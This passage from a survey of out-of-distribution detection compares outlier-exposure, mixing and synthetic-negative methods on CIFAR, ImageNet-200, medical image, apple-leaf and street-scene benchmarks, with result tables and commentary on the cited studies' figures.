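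| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 48.2 | 31.7 | 54.8 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 35.4 |
| T2FNorm | 26.5 | 12.8 | 58.5 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 25.3 |
| OE | 19.8 | 13.1 | 30.7 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 35.2 |
| OCL | 22.6 | 14.4 | 30.5 | 51.1 | 51.6 | 34.3 |
| MixOE | 51.5 | 33.8 | 55.2 | 63.9 | 58.0 | 40.1 |

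T2FNorm, which uses no outliers, achieved about three quarters of OE's improvement over plain confidence on CIFAR-10 near-OOD images. It also had the lowest FPR95 in the table on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 far-OOD images. CIFAR-100 near-OOD images were the only case where outliers made a large difference that T2FNorm couldn't match, and there the training outliers resemble one of the test sets. OE and the reject class performed similarly, which fits Bitterwolf and colleagues' finding that the choice between them matters less than having outliers.

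These baselines are not entirely independent of the earlier results. Several of the CIFAR rows match OpenOOD's published AUROC figures to the second decimal place, including the spread between runs, so Wan and colleagues probably copied them. Their OE AUROC for ImageNet-200 near-OOD images is 84.5%, slightly below OpenOOD's 84.8%.

Wan and colleagues give MixOE's FPR95 on ImageNet-200 near-OOD images as 86.79% in one table and 57.95% in another. The 86.79% is almost certainly a misprint, because their average over the near and far groups, 49.03%, is consistent only with 57.95%, and 86.79 is also the accuracy in the last cell of the row above.

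Neither comparison includes BOOD, SynOOD or other methods that draw negatives with diffusion models. The evidence for those still comes mostly from their developers.

### Moving real outliers closer

MixOE's poor results are relevant to the 2020 proposal, because the method was designed to supply negatives close to the known classes. It blends a labelled image with a real outlier, either pixel by pixel or by pasting in a rectangle, and gives the blend the target

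λ × (correct label) + (1 − λ) × (uniform distribution)

where λ is the labelled image's share. With 100 classes, a blend of 60% sparrow and 40% teapot gets a target of 0.604 for "sparrow" and 0.004 for every other class. Confidence should therefore fall steadily as an image moves from the known class towards the outlier.

MixOE did much better in its original tests. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* uses four sets of closely related classes: aircraft models, car models, butterflies and birds. Each classifier learned 90 to 200 classes, and another 12 to 55 served as unknowns. The outliers were web photographs, from which the researchers had removed 491,000 images related to the four subjects.

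The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of unknown images the classifier rejected, compared with plain confidence. The MixOE figures are for the version that pastes rectangles. "Same subject" means, for example, unknown birds for a bird classifier.

| Known classes | OE, same subject | MixOE, same subject | OE, other subjects | MixOE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −1.3 | +8.0 | +27.6 | +28.0 |
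| Cars | −3.6 | +12.8 | +12.5 | +12.5 |
| Butterflies | −1.8 | +7.4 | +4.9 | +5.4 |
| Birds | −1.0 | +4.3 | +29.3 | +23.2 |

Training on ordinary outliers, which were web photographs, helped the bird classifier reject cars but not unfamiliar birds. A plot of the network's features may explain the difference: the web photographs surrounded the images of other subjects, while many unknown birds lay close to the known birds or among them. The blends reached further into that region. They also raised accuracy by about one point on average, perhaps because blends close to a known class act as extra training examples of it.

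Even so, the best bird classifier still accepted about 73% of the unknown birds.

The two sets of results probably differ because the outliers start at different distances from the known images. For a bird classifier, web photographs without birds start much too far away, so moving them closer helps. In OpenOOD, the permitted outliers already resemble some of the near-OOD images, and blending them with known images may only blur the distinction. A hostile or careless implementation is an unlikely explanation, because the benchmark and MixOE have the same lead author. The CIFAR-10 result is noisy, however, with a standard deviation of almost eight points.

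The two tests also differ in what they count as unknown. CIFAR-100 contains leopards, and OpenOOD counts it as an error if a CIFAR-10 classifier confidently calls one a cat. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* questions whether a classifier trained on cats should reject leopards. A new bird species is more clearly unknown when every known class is a single species.

Another experiment compared MixOE's blends with blends of two known classes, which got ordinary mixed labels. The known-class blends improved detection of unknowns from the same subject, but less than MixOE did, and they rarely helped with other subjects. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the two kinds of in-between image, and it favours blends that include images from outside the known classes. The experiment did not test known-class blends with uniform targets, which would be closer to the 2020 proposal.

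When the researchers simply combined the two kinds of training, using known-class blends with mixed labels and unblended outliers with uniform targets, accuracy fell by up to 10%. Rejection of unknowns fell as much as 20 points below plain confidence for the same subject. The researchers attribute this to conflicting targets for images with similar features. Lee, Park and colleagues had combined outliers with mixup on CIFAR without these losses, so the conflict may be specific to classes that are already hard to tell apart.

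### Medical images

In medicine, an unknown image may show a disease that was missing from the training data, or it may come from the wrong kind of scan. *Know Your Space* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka et al., 2023) tested both cases on ten datasets, including images of skin lesions, blood cells, colorectal tissue and abdominal organs. It compared several ways of making synthetic training images while keeping the network and the energy-based loss the same.

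Like VOS, Narayanaswamy and colleagues sample features from the outer edge of each class, but they train the classifier to treat these features as known instead of as outliers. Their outliers are training images distorted beyond recognition in one of two ways. The first applies strong distortions, cuts the image into 16 patches and shuffles them. The second passes the image through large random filters.

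The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over their ten datasets. NDA is an earlier method that makes outliers by altering images directly.

| Method | Unknown classes | Other kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised ODIN, no outliers | 64.8 | 81.5 |
| VOS | 58.0 | 67.6 |
| NDA | 59.9 | 89.8 |
| Edge features as known, distorted images as outliers | 86.5 | 98.5 |

VOS did worse than guessing at detecting unknown classes on four of the ten datasets. Treating the edge of a class as unknown may be a mistake when patients with the same disease vary a lot, since the edge then contains real but unusual cases. Training on in-between images carries the same risk, because an image meant to fall between a fish and a hen may really show an odd-looking hen.

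The comparison changes both the known-side images and the outliers, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. In a version of NDA that made extra known-side images by distorting pictures instead of sampling features, average AUROC rose to 70.7% on unknown classes but fell to 82.3% on other kinds of image, so both choices seem to matter. Eight of the ten datasets consist of images only 28 pixels wide. A detector trained to reject distorted images might also reject a poor-quality scan of a familiar disease.

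### Apple leaves

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared methods on photographs of apple leaves in five classes (four diseases and "healthy"). The training set had 8,527 leaf images, and the outliers were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O. The table gives FPR95 in percent for three sets of unknown images.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 93.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
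| Energy score, no retraining | 93.4 | 99.5 | 95.6 | 99.6 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 94.2 | 90.4 | 66.0 | 74.5 |
| OE | 93.6 | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 |
| Energy loss with outliers | 92.3 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 |
| Reject class | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

(Accuracy here is an average over the classes, with equal weight for each.)

The reject class was almost perfect, while OE still accepted 85% of the flowers. Shah treats the reject class as only an upper bound because it uses labelled outliers, but OE and the energy loss also trained on the same 1,600 photographs as outliers. The more important difference is how the networks were trained. The reject-class network started from general ImageNet weights and used separate yes-or-no outputs, while the OE network started from the finished leaf classifier and trained at a much lower learning rate. Separate outputs alone, without any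 outliers, cut FPR95 on flowers by a quarter, so the reject label can't account for all of the improvement.

Leaf photographs are also so alike that "not an apple leaf" may be an easy class to learn. A farmer would be more likely to photograph an unfamiliar disease or a leaf from another crop, and the test included neither. Shah removed images from the rarer categories to simplify the task, but they would have made a harder test.

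Shah writes that rescoring with the energy score meaningfully improved on plain confidence without retraining, but the table shows almost no change. A score based on distance to the nearest training images did much better. On the ordinary classifier, it separated leaves from flowers with an AUROC of 0.81, close to the 0.83 that OE achieved with plain confidence. The ordinary classifier had evidently learned features that distinguish flowers from leaves, though its confidence didn't reflect them.

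OE was also hard to train on such a small dataset. Training from scratch, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, did not converge reliably. When the learning rate and the weight on the outliers were both too high, the network began to give nearly uniform outputs on the leaves as well.

### Objects on the road

In a street scene, the danger is more likely to be a single unfamiliar object, such as a sofa on an ordinary road, than a wholly unfamiliar scene. One approach is segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. *Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition* (2021) describes pasting patches from unrelated photographs into street scenes to teach the network where an unknown object begins and ends. This improved outlier detection with little loss in ordinary segmentation.

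Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues (2024) warn in *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* that real negatives may overlap with the test objects, making a method look better than it is. They generate the patches with a normalising flow, a model that can calculate the probability of any image it produces, and train it to produce patches at the border of the known data. The training rewards the flow for covering all of that data, which should help with the poor coverage that Vernekar and colleagues found with GANs. In *Hybrid Open-set Segmentation with Synthetic Negative Data*, Grcić and Šegvić (2023) combine such negatives with an anomaly score that uses both a generative model and a classifier, because the two tend to fail in different ways.

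Object detectors have a further problem. They draw boxes around the objects they know and learn to treat everything else as background, so an unknown object may get no box at all. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, train the detector to find unknown objects directly. Their method, SynOE-OD, has four steps:

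1. A language model lists 90 kinds of object that would be unusual in a street.
2. Stable Diffusion paints them into street photographs, either in place of a known object or on an empty stretch of road.
3. Grounding DINO, a pretrained detector that finds objects from a text description, checks each result and corrects its box.
4. An ordinary detector trains on the edited photographs, with one extra class for all the unusual objects.

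The check in step 3 matters because the generator sometimes draws the wrong object. In 1,307 cases it replaced a car with another car. Restoring the original images, so that these cars no longer counted as unknown objects, raised the detector's score on cars from 51.0 to 54.7. The same kind of error occurs when an image generator draws an ordinary cat instead of the requested hybrid, and few of the fusion experiments checked for it.

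The table shows how average precision changed when Ilyas and colleagues varied the share of edited photographs they kept. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, places the boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. The first three rows show results on real unknown objects.

| Test | None kept | A quarter kept | Half kept | All kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
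| RoadObstacle | 12.0 | 46.4 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| RoadAnomaly | 2.4 | 26.1 | 26.2 | 26.0 |
| LostAndFound | 5.2 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Known objects | 40.4 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 38.7 |

Using a quarter of the edited photographs gave over 90% of the improvement from using all of them on every test, and lowered the score on known objects by only 0.4 points. Synthetic objects then made up 3.3% of the labelled objects. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, blends made up half of every training batch, and accuracy fell noticeably.

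The overlap that worried Grcić and colleagues does not explain the result. Twenty of the 90 kinds of object also occur in the tests, and removing them worsened a standard detector's results by at most 1.5 points. With Grounding DINO as the detector, removing 20 other kinds worsened results slightly more than removing these 20 did on two of the three tests, which suggests that variety matters more than including the objects that occur in the tests.

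VOS failed here too, finding 3% of the unknown objects on RoadObstacle, compared with 26% for a detector trained only on known objects and 85% for SynOE-OD. VOS trains a detector to classify the boxes it draws, so it doesn't help with objects the detector never boxes. SynOE-OD is still far from ready for use in self-driving cars, because about half of the unknown objects it reported on RoadObstacle and two thirds of those on LostAndFound were false alarms.

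### Whether pretrained models make this unnecessary

A network trained on a vast collection of images might recognise that an object is unfamiliar without special training. Zhang and colleagues took two such models, neither trained on outliers, and compared them on the full ImageNet with a network of the same design trained only on labelled ImageNet images. CLIP, which matches images to text, was much better on far-OOD images but showed no clear advantage on near-OOD ones. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, was better on both, with only a simple final layer added to turn its features into classes.

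Higher accuracy alone does not ensure that a network can detect unknown images. In the same benchmark, two transformer networks trained on ImageNet classified about 81% of images correctly, against 76% for an older ResNet-50, but were no better at detecting unknown ones. Pretraining can also lose much of its value when a developer adapts the model to a narrow task. Shah's leaf classifier started from ImageNet weights, yet its confidence was useless for rejecting images of cars.

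The street-scene results allow a more direct comparison, because Grounding DINO can look for unusual objects without further training.

| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, no further training | 48.3 | 19.5 | 26.4 |
| Standard detector with synthetic outliers | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Grounding DINO with synthetic outliers | 54.3 | 29.3 | 29.2 |

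Without further training, Grounding DINO matched the specially trained standard detector on RoadObstacle but was clearly behind on the other two tests. Training it on synthetic outliers improved all three results, though some of that gain may come from training on street scenes in general, which the original model lacked. SynOOD reports a similar result for classification, where fine-tuning CLIP on synthetic negatives improved its outlier detection on ImageNet.

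Pretrained models have raised the baseline, but negatives still help, at least in these tests. Such models are also now the usual way to make negatives. SynOE-OD, for example, uses three pretrained models. But the CLIP and DINOv2 results date from 2023, and none of these studies includes a current general-purpose model. A developer could give such a model the list of known classes and ask whether a picture shows none of them.
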